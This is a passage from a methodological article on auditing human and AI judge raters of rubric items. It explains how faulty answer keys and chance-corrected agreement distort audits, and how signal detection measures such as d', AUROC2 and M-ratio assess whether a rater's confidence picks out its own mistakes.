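Agreement figures can also greatly overstate how well graders agree. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), two instructors independently graded computer science students' research proposals on 36 criteria, and the students' reviews of one another's proposals on 24. Most criteria had two or three possible scores. With partial credit for near misses, agreement averaged 0.79 on the proposals and 0.89 on the reviews, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.20 and 0.13.

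This is partly because some criteria have lopsided results. If 95% of answers include a draft letter, two raters who said "yes" at random 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of answers without reading any of them. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example from a chemistry exam. On one criterion, a judge model matched the human graders on 27 of 29 responses, but kappa was zero, and the judge could have matched them just as often by marking the criterion as met for every response.

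Zyska and colleagues argue that raw agreement is more informative than chance-corrected measures for lopsided criteria, because chance-corrected measures can be very low even when raters rarely disagree. They have a point, since a kappa near zero doesn't show that the labels are wrong, but it does mean the sample has too few failures to show whether raters can recognise one. The auditor can fix this by adding answers that fail, such as plenty of answers without a letter for the tenant's letter item.

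Lopsided results are only part of the explanation. Even raw agreement on the proposals was lower for methodology (0.62) than for form and structure (0.97). Content remained hard to judge, although the instructors had calibration sessions and written guidelines.

### What a faulty key does to an audit

The HealthBench figures show how much damage a plausible-looking key can do. Assume for the moment that every case has a right answer, and that two equally good physicians make their mistakes independently. If each errs with probability $e$, they split whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

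$$2e(1-e) = 0.225 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.13$$

Each physician is then wrong about 13% of the time. Now let one of them supply the key for a rater who is correct on 90% of verdicts and whose mistakes are also independent. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the auditor would expect:

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater right | 784 matches | 116 apparent errors |
| Rater wrong | 87 apparent errors | 13 matches |

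The auditor counts 203 errors and concludes that the rater is about 80% accurate, but 116 of those errors (57%) are the key's mistakes. The auditor also misses the 13 cases in the last cell, where the rater and the key are both wrong, because with only two possible verdicts, their verdicts match.

Errors in the key would account for an even larger share of a better rater's apparent errors, about 88% if the rater were correct 98% of the time. They would also severely distort a test of whether a rater knows when it is wrong. If the 90% rater were confident in every correct verdict and doubtful about every wrong one, it would still appear, when scored against this key, to have been confident in 57% of its mistakes.

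The assumption that errors are independent matters a lot, because a fluent but false answer can fool both the rater and the physician. Their errors then match, and the audit overstates the rater's accuracy. The 13% estimate has the same problem, because two physicians who make the same mistake don't disagree, so their true error rate could be higher. For normative criteria, there may be no true error rate to estimate.

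When the key's error rates are known, an auditor can correct the overall accuracy figure. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out the method for people who mark a model's answers, and it works equally well for people who mark a rater's verdicts. Let $\theta$ be the rater's true accuracy, $s$ the chance that the key marks a correct verdict as correct, and $\alpha$ the chance that it marks a wrong verdict as correct. The measured accuracy is

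$$r = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta)$$

and solving for the true accuracy gives

$$\theta = \frac{r-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.797, $s$ is 0.871 and $\alpha$ is 0.129, so the formula returns 0.90, as it should.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same kind of correction when a judge model does the marking. In one example, the judge accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. A system that is 50% accurate would then score too high, at 60%, and one that is 90% accurate would score too low, at 84%. The gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 24.

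The correction requires estimates of $s$ and $\alpha$ from cases with trustworthy answers, and Choi and colleagues show that auditing more verdicts can't remove the uncertainty in those estimates. Even if both rates are known exactly, the correction multiplies the figure's variance by $1/(s-\alpha)^2$. In the HealthBench example this factor is about 1.8, so the auditor needs nearly twice as many verdicts for the same precision. If nobody knows how reliable the key is, one label per case generally isn't enough to recover the true accuracy.

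The formula also corrects the average accuracy without showing which 116 verdicts in the key are wrong. An auditor interested in confidence could correct the accuracy separately at each confidence level, as Choi and colleagues do for groups of model answers, but that requires the key to be equally reliable at every level. It probably isn't, because cases that make a rater hesitate are often hard for physicians too.

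A more direct remedy is to recheck the 203 mismatches. If an adjudicator gets all of them right, only the rater's own 87 errors still count against the rater. The measured accuracy is then 91.3%, which is slightly too high because the 13 mistakes the rater shares with the key remain hidden among the matches. Checking a random sample of the matches would show roughly how many there are. The adjudicator shouldn't know which verdict came from the rater and which from the key.

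### Finding the words that cause disagreement

Adjudicating cases one by one is unnecessary work if the same phrase causes each disagreement. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) compared two annotators' verdicts on images of objects such as sarees and guide canes. One annotator had written the rubric after workshops with people from the community concerned, and the other had not attended. They agreed on only 58% of images for the item that a Kasavu saree must not have "heavy" embellishment. The rubric's writer knew from the workshops that a patterned gold border was fine but extra decoration on the rest of the cloth was not. The other annotator thought the item forbade any embellishment.

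A smaller misunderstanding concerned the rule that a guide cane must have white "sections". The second annotator thought this meant at least two. Agreement was 88%, and Johnson and colleagues point out that "at least one section" would remove the doubt.

Agreement can even fall below chance when graders apply a standard that the criterion doesn't state. On a partial-credit criterion in the chemistry exam, the judge model matched the human graders on just 5 of 32 responses, because it gave credit where they had not. The graders may have reserved this credit for students who had missed the full explanation, a rule that a judge couldn't have guessed from the wording.

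Rao and Callison-Burch also compared two judge models on 2,793 pairs of verdicts about AI-written research reports and found that they disagreed on 21.5%. The rate was 27.9% for criteria that called for critical analysis, such as assessing strengths and limitations, and 14% to 15% for those about enumeration and depth. It was 36.7% for numerical thresholds, which is surprising because they seem easy to check, but that group had only 30 pairs. Rao and Callison-Burch grouped the criteria by keyword, the groups overlapped, and both judges were models, so these differences only suggest which kinds of criteria to examine. They don't show that human experts would disagree on the same wordings or that rewriting them would help.

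*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding the troublesome items systematically by having several people answer every item before anyone fixes a key. The auditor then looks only at texts where at least one person said yes. Suppose five people judge whether each of 100 answers accuses the landlord of dishonesty. All five say no to 90 of them. At least one person says yes to each of the other ten, but all five say yes to only two. They are unanimous on 92 of the 100 answers, which looks excellent, but on only two of the ten the auditor looks at.

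Rair and colleagues tried this on sentences from commercial documents, using nine yes-or-no criteria for different reasons to buy. The unstable judgments were concentrated in a few criteria. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one, although the scheme allowed only one label. The counts show where votes split, but people still have to work out whether the cause is unclear wording or a legitimate difference of opinion.

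### Repairing an item or giving up its key

When people disagree about an item, the practical test is to show them each other's reasons and any document that bears on the point. If one of them had overlooked a clause that sets a deadline, for example, seeing it settles the disagreement and the adjudicator can record the answer. If they were applying different rules, the item's writer needs to state the standard. Examples of borderline cases help, because words such as "heavy" are hard to define in a sentence.

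Stating a standard, however, changes what counts as an error. Rair and colleagues distinguish prescriptive labelling, which asks everyone to apply a single interpretation, from descriptive labelling, which records how people's judgments vary. The tenant's rubric could prescribe that a threat of court action is disportionate for sums below £500. Any rater could then apply the rule, and an auditor could check whether they had done so correctly. But a rater's failure to follow the rule would not be evidence of poor judgment about proportion. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and another tenant might reasonably choose £100.

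Raters should also be able to report that an item can't be answered. If an answer to the tenant refers to an attached letter that the rater can't open, a forced yes or no has little to do with the rater's skill. Rao and Callison-Burch's software allows a "cannot assess" verdict, while Johnson and colleagues counted a criterion as met when the image didn't show enough to tell. Either policy can work if the key and the raters both follow it.

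Dropping a disputed item is the easiest remedy and sometimes the right one, especially when the item matters little. But it can also lose something important. In the workshops on guide canes, participants disagreed about whether an image of a cane with red tape, which often signals that the user is deafblind, was appropriate, so the researchers left the point out of the rubric. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the agreed criteria risks reproducing the dominant view.

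An item is a value item if informed people still disagree about it after they have seen the same evidence and agreed on what the words mean. It can stay in the rubric without a key. Sometimes the writer can add a checkable question beside it and give that question a key. In the tenant's rubric, for example, the writer can follow the item on proportion with "Does the answer suggest a written request before court action?", which anyone can check against the text.

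## Collecting verdicts and confidence, and measuring metacognitive sensitivity

Once the key is ready, the auditor can give the checkable items to a rater. Suppose the rater judges 50 answers to tenants on eight checkable criteria each, for a total of 400 items. The auditor has added enough bad answers that exactly half of the items are truly met. For simplicity, assume the key contains no errors.

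### Asking for the verdict and the confidence

Before seeing the key or anyone else's verdict, the rater marks each item "met" or "not met" and reports its confidence in that verdict. A rater that learns two colleagues said "met" will probably become more confident for that reason alone, and the audit would then partly measure trust in colleagues.

The auditor should ask raters "How likely is it that your verdict is correct?" rather than "How likely is it that the item is met?" The answers differ when the verdict is "not met". Someone who is 95% sure that the letter is missing should answer 95% to the first question and 5% to the second. The lowest sensible answer to the first is 50%, because a rater who expects to do worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no item should switch verdicts. The labels on the scale should make this clear. Otherwise one person may use "0% confident" for a pure guess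 and another for a verdict they think is wrong.

It is probably best to collect the verdict and the confidence in a single response. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments in which people made decisions and rated their confidence. M-ratios from two halves of the same person's data had an average correlation of 0.83 when people gave the decision and confidence together, and 0.51 when they rated their confidence in a separate response afterwards. The experiments differed in other ways, so the timing may not explain the whole gap. A person can give both with one click on a scale from "certainly not met" to "certainly met", and a judge model can give both in one reply.

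A second way to get a confidence figure from a judge model is to read the probability it assigned to the word "met" when it produced its verdict. Steyvers and Peters report that these probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence figures models output when asked. However, the probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and even when they are available, an auditor should test the signal that people will rely on.

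The auditor should also fix the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asked three small open models factual questions at seven temperatures and measured confidence as the average probability of the words in each answer. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, confidence got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the answers got worse, with one model's accuracy falling from 59.2% to 33.6%. An audit therefore describes a judge only at the temperature tested.

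### How well the rater judges the items

Suppose the rater's 400 verdicts come out like this:

| | Truly met | Truly unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Rater says "met" | 160 | 60 |
| Rater says "not met" | 40 | 140 |

The rater is right on 160 + 140 = 300 items, so its accuracy is 75%. Accuracy depends on both how well the rater can tell met items from unmet ones and how readily it says "met". Signal detection theory separates these two factors.

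The calculation starts from two proportions. The hit rate $H$ is the share of met items that the rater calls met, here 160/200 = 0.8. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of unmet items that it wrongly calls met, here 60/200 = 0.3. The theory treats each item as giving the rater some amount of evidence that the item is met. The amounts for met items form one bell curve and the amounts for unmet items form another of the same width, further down the scale. The rater says "met" whenever the evidence passes some cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves, counted in standard deviations, is

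$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. For this rater,

$$d' = z(0.8) - z(0.3) = 0.84 - (-0.52) \approx 1.37$$

A rater who can't tell the two kinds of item apart has a d' of 0.

This is useful for assessing a lenient rater, such as one who says "met" on 190 of the 200 met items and 110 of the 200 unmet ones. Its accuracy is only 70%, but its d' is about 1.52, so it distinguishes met from unmet items better than the first rater does. It loses accuracy because it says "met" too often. Stricter instructions might correct that, but they wouldn't help a rater who can't tell met items from unmet ones.

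Because d' doesn't measure leniency, an auditor should report the hit and false-alarm rates beside it. A developer who trains a model on lenient verdicts will reward bad answers even if d' is high. The d' calculation also doesn't use the confidence reports, so d' alone can't show whether the rater is more confident when its verdicts are right.

### How well confidence picks out the mistakes

Now suppose that the rater had two confidence levels to choose from and used them as follows:

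| | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 195 | 45 |
| Low confidence | 105 | 55 |

It was highly confident on 65% of its correct verdicts and 45% of its wrong ones. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) call these the type 2 hit rate and the type 2 false-alarm rate, written here as $H_2$ and $F_2$. "Type 1" refers to judging the items and "type 2" to judging one's own verdicts.

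AUROC2 is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In this audit, the correct verdict has high confidence and the wrong one low confidence in 0.65 × 0.55 = 35.75% of such pairs. The two verdicts have the same confidence in 48.5% of pairs. Adding half of the ties gives

$$\text{AUROC2} = 0.3575 + \frac{0.485}{2} = 0.60$$

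To find the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve, the auditor treats each confidence level in turn as the boundary between "high" and "low", plots the resulting pairs of $H_2$ and $F_2$, and measures the area under the curve that joins them. With only two confidence levels, this area equals $0.5 + (H_2 - F_2)/2$.

A second rater is also right on 300 of 400 items, but is highly confident on 55% of both its correct and its wrong verdicts. Its AUROC2 is 0.50, the same as if it had picked its confidence at random. Rechecking the first rater's 160 low-confidence verdicts would find 55 mistakes, while rechecking 160 of the second rater's would find about 40, as many as in a random sample. An AUROC2 of 0.60 is therefore useful, but the recheck would still miss 45 of the first rater's 100 mistakes.

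AUROC2 depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, so it can't show whether "90%" means 90%. For that, the auditor draws a calibration curve, with stated confidence along the bottom and the share of correct verdicts up the side. A perfectly calibrated rater's points lie on the diagonal. Suppose the first rater's "high" stands for 90% and its "low" for 60%. It was right on 195 of 240 high-confidence verdicts, or 81%, and on 105 of 160 low-confidence ones, or 66%. It is overconfident at the top of the scale and slightly underconfident at the bottom. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the two gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts:

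$$\frac{240 \times 8.75 + 160 \times 5.625}{400} = 7.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the second rater's two confidence levels stand for 76% and 74%, its calibration error is only one point, much lower than the first rater's. But relabelling the levels won't help the second rater, while it easily fixes the first rater's error, because anyone with the curve can read its "90%" as 81%.

Fleming and Lau advise against putting $H_2$ and $F_2$ into the formula for d', which would give $z(0.65) - z(0.45) \approx 0.51$ for the first rater. The formula requires bell curves of equal width. If the evidence for met and unmet items has that shape, the evidence behind correct and wrong verdicts can't, so the result changes with how freely the rater says "high". For example, a rater might have a d' of 1.37, lean towards neither verdict, and have confidence that perfectly reflects the evidence. The formula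 would give about 0.64 if this rater were highly confident on 90% of its correct verdicts and about 0.96 if it were highly confident on 30% of them, even though its self-knowledge is the same in both cases.

Cacioli's results show how much such assumptions can matter. In all 42 conditions, confidence scores were more spread out for correct answers than for wrong ones. On a measure that allows for unequal spread, a version of Mistral separated right from wrong answers better than a version of Llama, another family of open models, by 1.97 to 1.39. Cacioli concludes that Mistral is the more capable discriminator. But Llama scored higher on the area under the curve, by 0.77 to 0.71, and that measure assumes nothing about the shape of the score distributions. Cacioli also warns that the Mistral figure depends heavily on how the confidence scores are grouped. When the two measures disagree, the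 area under the curve seems safer to rely on.

### Allowing for skill

AUROC2 rises with a rater's skill at the task, even if self-knowledge stays the same. A rater who finds the items hard has to guess more often, and even perfect self-knowledge can't identify which guesses were lucky. Suppose two ideal raters use all their evidence when they report confidence, and each is highly confident on 65% of its correct verdicts. If one has a d' of 0.82 and the other a d' of 1.37, the first scores about 0.59 and the second about 0.66, although their self-knowledge is equally good. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* points out that this can create false correlations between tasks, because people who are skilled at two tasks will seem to have good self-knowledge on both.

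Meta-d' deals with this by asking how skilled an ideal rater would have to be to produce the observed confidence ratings. There is no formula that gives it directly. A program has to fit it, and Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, describes the steps:

1. Count how often the rater used each confidence level, separately for met items called met, met items called unmet, and so on through all four combinations.
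2. Imagine an ideal rater with some trial value of d' and the same leaning towards "met". Its confidence depends only on how far the evidence lies from the cut-off.
3. Work out how often this ideal rater would use each confidence level when right and when wrong.
4. Adjust the trial value, and the boundaries between confidence levels, until the predicted counts match the real ones as closely as possible.

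The value that fits best is meta-d'. The second table isn't quite enough to calculate it, because the table doesn't separate "met" from "not met" verdicts. Suppose the fit gives 0.82, which is close to what the pooled counts suggest. The M-ratio is then

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} = \frac{0.82}{1.37} \approx 0.6$$

If an ideal rater with the same skill were highly confident on 65% of its correct verdicts, it would be highly confident on about a third of its mistakes. The real rater was highly confident on 45% of its mistakes.

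Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence behind the decision is lost when the rater judges its own confidence, so 0.6 would mean a 40% loss. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) advises against assuming that a ratio below 1 shows lost evidence, because other things can change the ratio, such as a rater repeatedly shifting its threshold for "high" confidence. The ratio can also exceed 1, since a rater might notice a mistake just after giving its verdict and report low confidence.

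M-ratio requires two possible verdicts, so it suits items graded "met" or "not met" but not items with three grades, for which AUROC2 is the usual fallback. It also becomes erratic when d' is close to zero, because d' is its denominator. Rahnev recommends tasks with d' above 1, which corresponds to accuracy above roughly 69%.

M-ratio is also a poor measure of a rater's usefulness. If a rater has a d' of 0.5 and an M-ratio of 1, its confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones as well as its d' predicts, but its AUROC2 will still be low and its confidence won't help much in finding mistakes. AUROC2 is the measure to use when deciding which verdicts to recheck. M-ratio is for comparing the self-knowledge of raters who differ in skill.

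### How many verdicts an audit needs

Rahnev tested 17 measures of metacognition, including AUROC2, meta-d' and M-ratio, on six large sets of human data, all from simple visual decisions such as whether a display contained more X's or more O's. To check that the measures were valid, Rahnev lowered a few confidence ratings on correct trials and raised a few on wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should. Altering 2% of 400 trials, or eight ratings, lowered the average measure by about as much as it normally varied from one batch of 400 trials to another, so a few careless ratings can matter.

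In the comparison, AUROC2 and meta-d' rose steeply when the task got easier, while M-ratio fell only slightly, which supports the main argument for using M-ratio. No other measure was clearly better overall, and Rahnev still recommends M-ratio as the default, preferably alongside other measures.

The results on reliability were much worse. In one dataset, 70 people did the same task on six days. A reliability of 1 would mean that everyone got the same score each day. The table shows the reliability of M-ratio and of a cruder measure, the average confidence on correct trials minus the average on wrong ones.

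| Trials used | M-ratio | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Even with 400 trials, M-ratio poorly predicted how one person would compare with the others on another day. The confidence gap predicted this better, but perhaps only because it partly measures skill, which was stable (the reliability of d' was 0.84 at 400 trials). Rahnev cautions that these results all come from a single dataset.

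It's unclear how far these figures apply to judge models, because a model's performance doesn't vary from day to day as a person's does, and because reliability also depends on how much the raters differ. If one judge model has an M-ratio of 0.3 and another 0.9, ranking them correctly takes far fewer verdicts than if both are near 0.7. But an auditor who ranks several similar judges by M-ratio should expect the order to change with a new batch of items.

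Guggenmos approached the same question by simulation. Each simulated person took the test twice, so any difference between the two results was due to chance. At 80% accuracy and 400 to 600 trials, the two M-ratios correlated at about 0.8. At 60% accuracy the correlation was about 0.4, and even 1,000 trials raised it only to 0.6. Results were similar in the Confidence Database, where Guggenmos compared two halves of the same session rather than separate sessions. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 trials and an accuracy of about 80%. For studies with fewer than 600 trials, Guggenmos advises moving implausible values to the nearest end of a range from 0 to 1.6. In studies with under 200 trials, 4% of people had a negative M-ratio and 10% had one above 1.5.

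Very accurate raters cause the opposite problem, because they make few errors to study. A judge that is right 95% of the time makes only 20 errors in 400 items. The auditor would need 2,000 items with a trustworthy key to collect 100 errors, the number in the worked example.

When there are many raters and few verdicts from each, hierarchical estimation can help. It fits all the raters at once and assumes that their M-ratios cluster around a group average. The less data a rater has, the more their estimate is pulled towards that average. Fleming tested this on simulated groups of 20. Fitting each person separately and then averaging gave too many false alarms about the group's M-ratio when each person had fewer than about 200 trials. The hierarchical method kept the false alarm rate acceptable with as few as about 50 trials each.

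Hierarchical estimation would suit an audit of 20 crowdworkers who each judged 100 items, if the aim is to measure how well such workers recognize their own mistakes on average. It is less suitable for deciding which worker to trust, because each worker's estimate is influenced by the other workers' data. Guggenmos adds that hierarchical estimates from studies fitted separately aren't comparable, because each estimate depends on the group it was fitted with.

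### Problems with rubric data

These sample sizes assume that each trial is a fresh piece of evidence. Rubric verdicts usually aren't, because several of them concern the same answer. A rater who misreads a tenant's letter may get three items wrong at once. If $n$ verdicts come in groups of $m$, and two verdicts from the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

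$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 400 verdicts with eight per answer and a correlation of 0.2, this is 400/2.4, or about 167.

If the 400 verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the first rater's AUROC2 of 0.60 would run from about 0.54 to 0.66. With the same correction, it runs from about 0.51 to 0.69, which barely excludes 0.50, the value for a rater with no self-knowledge. To match the precision of 400 independent verdicts, the auditor would need 960 verdicts, which means 120 answers instead of 50.

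Adding more items per answer is a poor substitute for adding answers. If verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, one answer can never provide more information than five independent verdicts, however many items the rubric has, so 50 answers can't provide more than 250. The verdicts also share criteria. If a rater thinks that the word limit excludes the letter when the key includes it, it may make the same mistake in answer after answer. The auditor can estimate the uncertainty without knowing the correlation by recalculating the results on many random samples of whole answers, drawn with replacement, and seeing how much they vary. This accounts for shared answers but not for shared criteria, so it also helps to check whether the results hold when each criterion is left out in turn.

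An imbalance between met and unmet items distorts agreement figures and also makes d' unstable. Suppose 380 of the 400 items are met and 20 are unmet. If a rater says "met" every time, its hit and false-alarm rates are both 1, and its d' is undefined because $z(1)$ is infinite. Even for a better rater, the false-alarm rate depends on only 20 items. If a rater has 6 false alarms and a d' of 1.37, one more false alarm lowers its d' to 1.23. With 200 unmet items and the same false-alarm rate, one more would lower it by only about 0.01.

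Such data often have empty cells, since raters may make no high-confidence mistakes of one kind. Standard programs handle this by adding a fraction of a verdict to every cell, which Fleming warns can bias the result when there are few trials. Rahnev excluded anyone who gave the same response on more than 85% of trials or was more than 95% accurate. Those rules would exclude every good rater of the lopsided rubric. Adding bad answers, as in the worked audit, avoids the problem.

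The hardest problem to avoid is that rubric items differ in difficulty. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, give an extreme example in which half the trials are impossible and half are trivial. Applied to the tenants' rubric, 200 of the items might ask whether there is a letter, which the rater always gets right, and 200 might ask something on which it can only guess. It is highly confident on the first kind and not on the second. Its accuracy is again 75%, with 300 correct verdicts and 100 wrong ones. It is highly confident on 200 of the correct verdicts and none of the wrong ones, so

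$$\text{AUROC2} = 0.5 + \frac{0.667 - 0}{2} \approx 0.83$$

This looks far better than the first rater's 0.60. But within each kind of item, its confidence never varies and its AUROC2 is 0.50.

Rahnev and Fleming found a milder version of this effect in real data from 31 people, who judged which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast. The experiment adjusted the contrast as it went along, so some trials were easier than others. Analysing all the trials together, instead of only those at each person's most common contrast, raised M-ratio by 0.178 and AUROC2 by 0.034. Skill, measured by d', didn't change significantly, and the effect remained when both analyses used the same number of trials. Difficulty varied less in this experiment than in a typical rubric, which may include both counting words and interpreting a contract clause.

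They call the increase inflation, which is right if the aim is to measure something about the rater. The term is less clearly right if the aim is to find mistakes, because knowing that contract clauses are harder than word counts does help an auditor decide what to check. But the auditor could use that knowledge without confidence ratings, by rechecking every verdict about a clause. The ratings are useful only if they also help find mistakes among items of the same kind.

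The usual remedy is to calculate the measures separately for each level of difficulty and then average them, as *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* did with 90 easy and 90 difficult trials per person. In a rubric audit, the natural groups are the criteria, but the worked example has only 50 verdicts per criterion, far too few for a separate M-ratio. A reasonable compromise is to calculate AUROC2 within each criterion, average the results, and compare that average with the AUROC2 for all items together. If the average is close to 0.50 and the overall figure isn't, the rater mostly knows which criteria are hard.

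### Choosing a confidence scale for a model

Most researchers who ask language models for their confidence use a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether this is a good choice. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, multiple-choice questions, mathematical word problems and questions about common misconceptions. The models used very little of the scale, with each model's three most frequent numbers making up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini reported 100 on 68.4% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

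If a judge model gives a confidence of 100 for most of its verdicts, its confidence can't rank those verdicts, which limits any measure of metacognitive sensitivity. AUROC2, for example, counts every pair of them as a tie.

Dai and Wang then varied the scale. All six models, and a seventh added as a check, did better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's score on their version of M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. Models did worse on scales with unusual limits than on the standard one, and on a scale from 3 to 38 one model gave a number clearly outside the limits 21.2% of the time. Among the scales that ended at 100, the one that started at 60 lowered performance most consistently. The models still gave numbers close to 100, and GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.69.

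These scores aren't M-ratios in the usual sense, because Dai and Wang didn't fit meta-d'. They used the shortcut that Fleming and Lau advise against, with a fixed boundary between high and low confidence. They also calculated d' from the confidence reports, because their tasks had no equivalent of met and unmet items. The boundary may explain some of the results. At the lower of their two settings, confidence counted as high if it was more than nine tenths of the way up the scale. A report of 95 therefore counts as high on a scale from 0 to 100 but low on one from 60 to 100, where it is only 87.5% of the way up. Since 95 was the number GPT-5.2 reported most often, moving the bottom of the scale would have reclassified many of its reports even if its behaviour hadn't changed. The top two numbers also count as high on the 0–20 scale, but only the top one does on the 0–10 scale.

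The finding that models mostly report a few round numbers doesn't depend on the boundary, and it creates a problem for rubric audits. Confidence in a yes-or-no verdict logically runs from 50% to 100%, and models seem to handle shortened scales like this badly. The auditor can instead ask for a number from 0 to 20, where 0 means a pure guess and 20 means certainty, and convert it to a probability by multiplying by 2.5 and adding 50. A report of 16, for example, becomes 90%.

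A 21-point scale is too fine for fitting meta-d'. The program has to estimate a boundary between each pair of neighbouring confidence levels, separately for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so it would have to estimate 40 boundaries from 400 verdicts. Guggenmos merged the levels into at most six groups, which requires at most ten boundaries. AUROC2 can be calculated without merging levels or fixing a boundary, so an auditor can try two or three scales on a few hundred items, keep the one with the highest AUROC2, and then run the audit on new items.

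## What is known of human and model raters on checkable items

No study appears to have measured meta-d' for human raters on rubric items. The closest evidence comes from other tasks with right answers, such as checking facts, reviewing bookkeeping and classifying sentences. Some researchers asked raters how confident they were, some inferred confidence from how people worked, and others computed it from a model's repeated answers or the probabilities of its words. These methods can give different results for the same rater, so the studies are hard to compare directly.

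### Letting an AI's confidence decide who checks

In the Google DeepMind experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity*, people and an AI judged the accuracy of the same 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Whole answers were harder to label well, so the results apply to something like a single checkable item, not to the quality of a whole answer.

The human raters were 475 people recruited online and not selected for fact-checking skill. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task, split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

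| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding where its confidence was 0.62 or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide these sentences produced about 30 more correct verdicts, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

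We can also use the published figures to roughly estimate how well the AI's confidence predicted its mistakes. It made about 236 mistakes, about 111 of them in the 280 low-confidence sentences. Rechecking these sentences, the least confident 15%, would find about 47% of the mistakes. With 0.62 as the only boundary between high and low confidence, AUROC2 is about 0.68. That is useful, but rechecking only the low-confidence sentences would miss about 125 mistakes.

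The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. The paper gives two figures for the accuracy of the human majority, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix, both below the AI's.

The experiment can't show whether human raters knew when they were wrong. They reported their confidence on a four-point scale, but the researchers left those reports out of the analysis. The scoring also penalised raters for admitting they were unsure, because it counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

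In a follow-up, separate groups of people saw different parts of the AI's work. Seeing search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI judged correctly but worse on those it got wrong. Overall, this fuller help gave no clear improvement.

The 91.3% figure comes from a further round, where people who saw the evidence were right by majority vote on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. People from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the gain may come from practice. By a later round, unaided individuals had improved to 82.7% on the full set, and seeing the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

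Paying people for accuracy didn't help much. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 67.3% without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) also found no benefit from bonuses when people checked emissions tables that an AI had filled in. In that study, people who liked AI less were more accurate because they missed fewer of its errors.

### Inferring confidence from how people work

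Asking raters for their confidence on every item takes time. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, tried to infer it from raters' behaviour instead. They used six months of records from an accounting system in which an AI categorised transactions and bookkeepers confirmed or corrected its choices. The records cover 541,621 decisions by 483 bookkeepers, who confirmed the AI's choice 71% of the time.

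The researchers scored each pairing of a reviewer with a client for expertise, based on whether the reviewer worked at a good pace, rarely reversed their own decisions, and confirmed or corrected in steady runs. Pace scored highest when the reviewer averaged 30 to 300 seconds per decision, so working faster did not always raise the score. The researchers measured correctness by survival, meaning that no other reviewer later overturned the correction.

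The profile gave higher scores to reviewers whose corrections survived less often. Among pairs with few reversals, 1,211 had a survival rate of at least 85%. Their corrections survived 99.2% of the time, and they scored 70.1 on the profile. The other 577 had a survival rate of 5.2% and scored 76.2.

The researchers grouped the pairs by survival, which makes the gap between 99.2% and 5.2% less striking. The main finding is that the profile did not rank the group with higher survival first. A comparison that grouped pairs by profile score had a similar result, with corrections surviving 68.8% of the time for high-scoring pairs and 98.7% for low-scoring ones.

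Survival is also only a proxy for correctness. A mistaken correction survives if nobody looks at it again, and a later reviewer can wrongly reverse a sound one. Corrections that reviewers reverse themselves don't count against them, which may make people who often revise their work look more accurate than they are.

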